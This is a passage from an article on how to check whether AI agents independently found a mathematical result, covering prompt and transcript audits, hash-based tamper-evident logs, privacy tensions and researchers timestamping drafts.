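| People steered the agents toward the answer | No | All prompts and full transcripts, with times |
| Both groups used the same published work or data | No, even if that work is in the training data | Transcripts showing what the agents read and when |

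OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which could help determine whether anyone suggested the method to the agents. The agents working on Navier–Stokes also sent 2.7 million messages. Reading them all would be a huge job, so an investigator would probably search for the first mention of the key idea and work backwards to find its source.

The lab keeps all these records, so an outsider also needs to know that nobody has edited them. A lab could make later edits detectable by adding a hash of each day's access logs and transcripts to a transparency log. It could still leave out a conversation from the start, and the records would not cover what people said to each other in person.

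Keeping more records can also harm users' privacy. When a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, the company objected that users had chosen to delete some of them. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* describes this as a growing tension between transparency and privacy. Access logs are less of a privacy risk because they can record who opened a conversation without keeping its text.

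Scientists can partly protect themselves by publishing a dated hash of a draft, with a secret random number added, before they put the draft into a chatbot. If a lab later announces the same result, they can reveal the draft to prove that they had it first, though not that the lab copied it. This might help the Copenhagen team more than Buckmaster and Alpöge, whose priority on the forced Euler problem OpenAI already accepts.

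The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, warned that even a rumor of progress on a major problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Researchers would therefore be wise not to mention which problem their draft solves.
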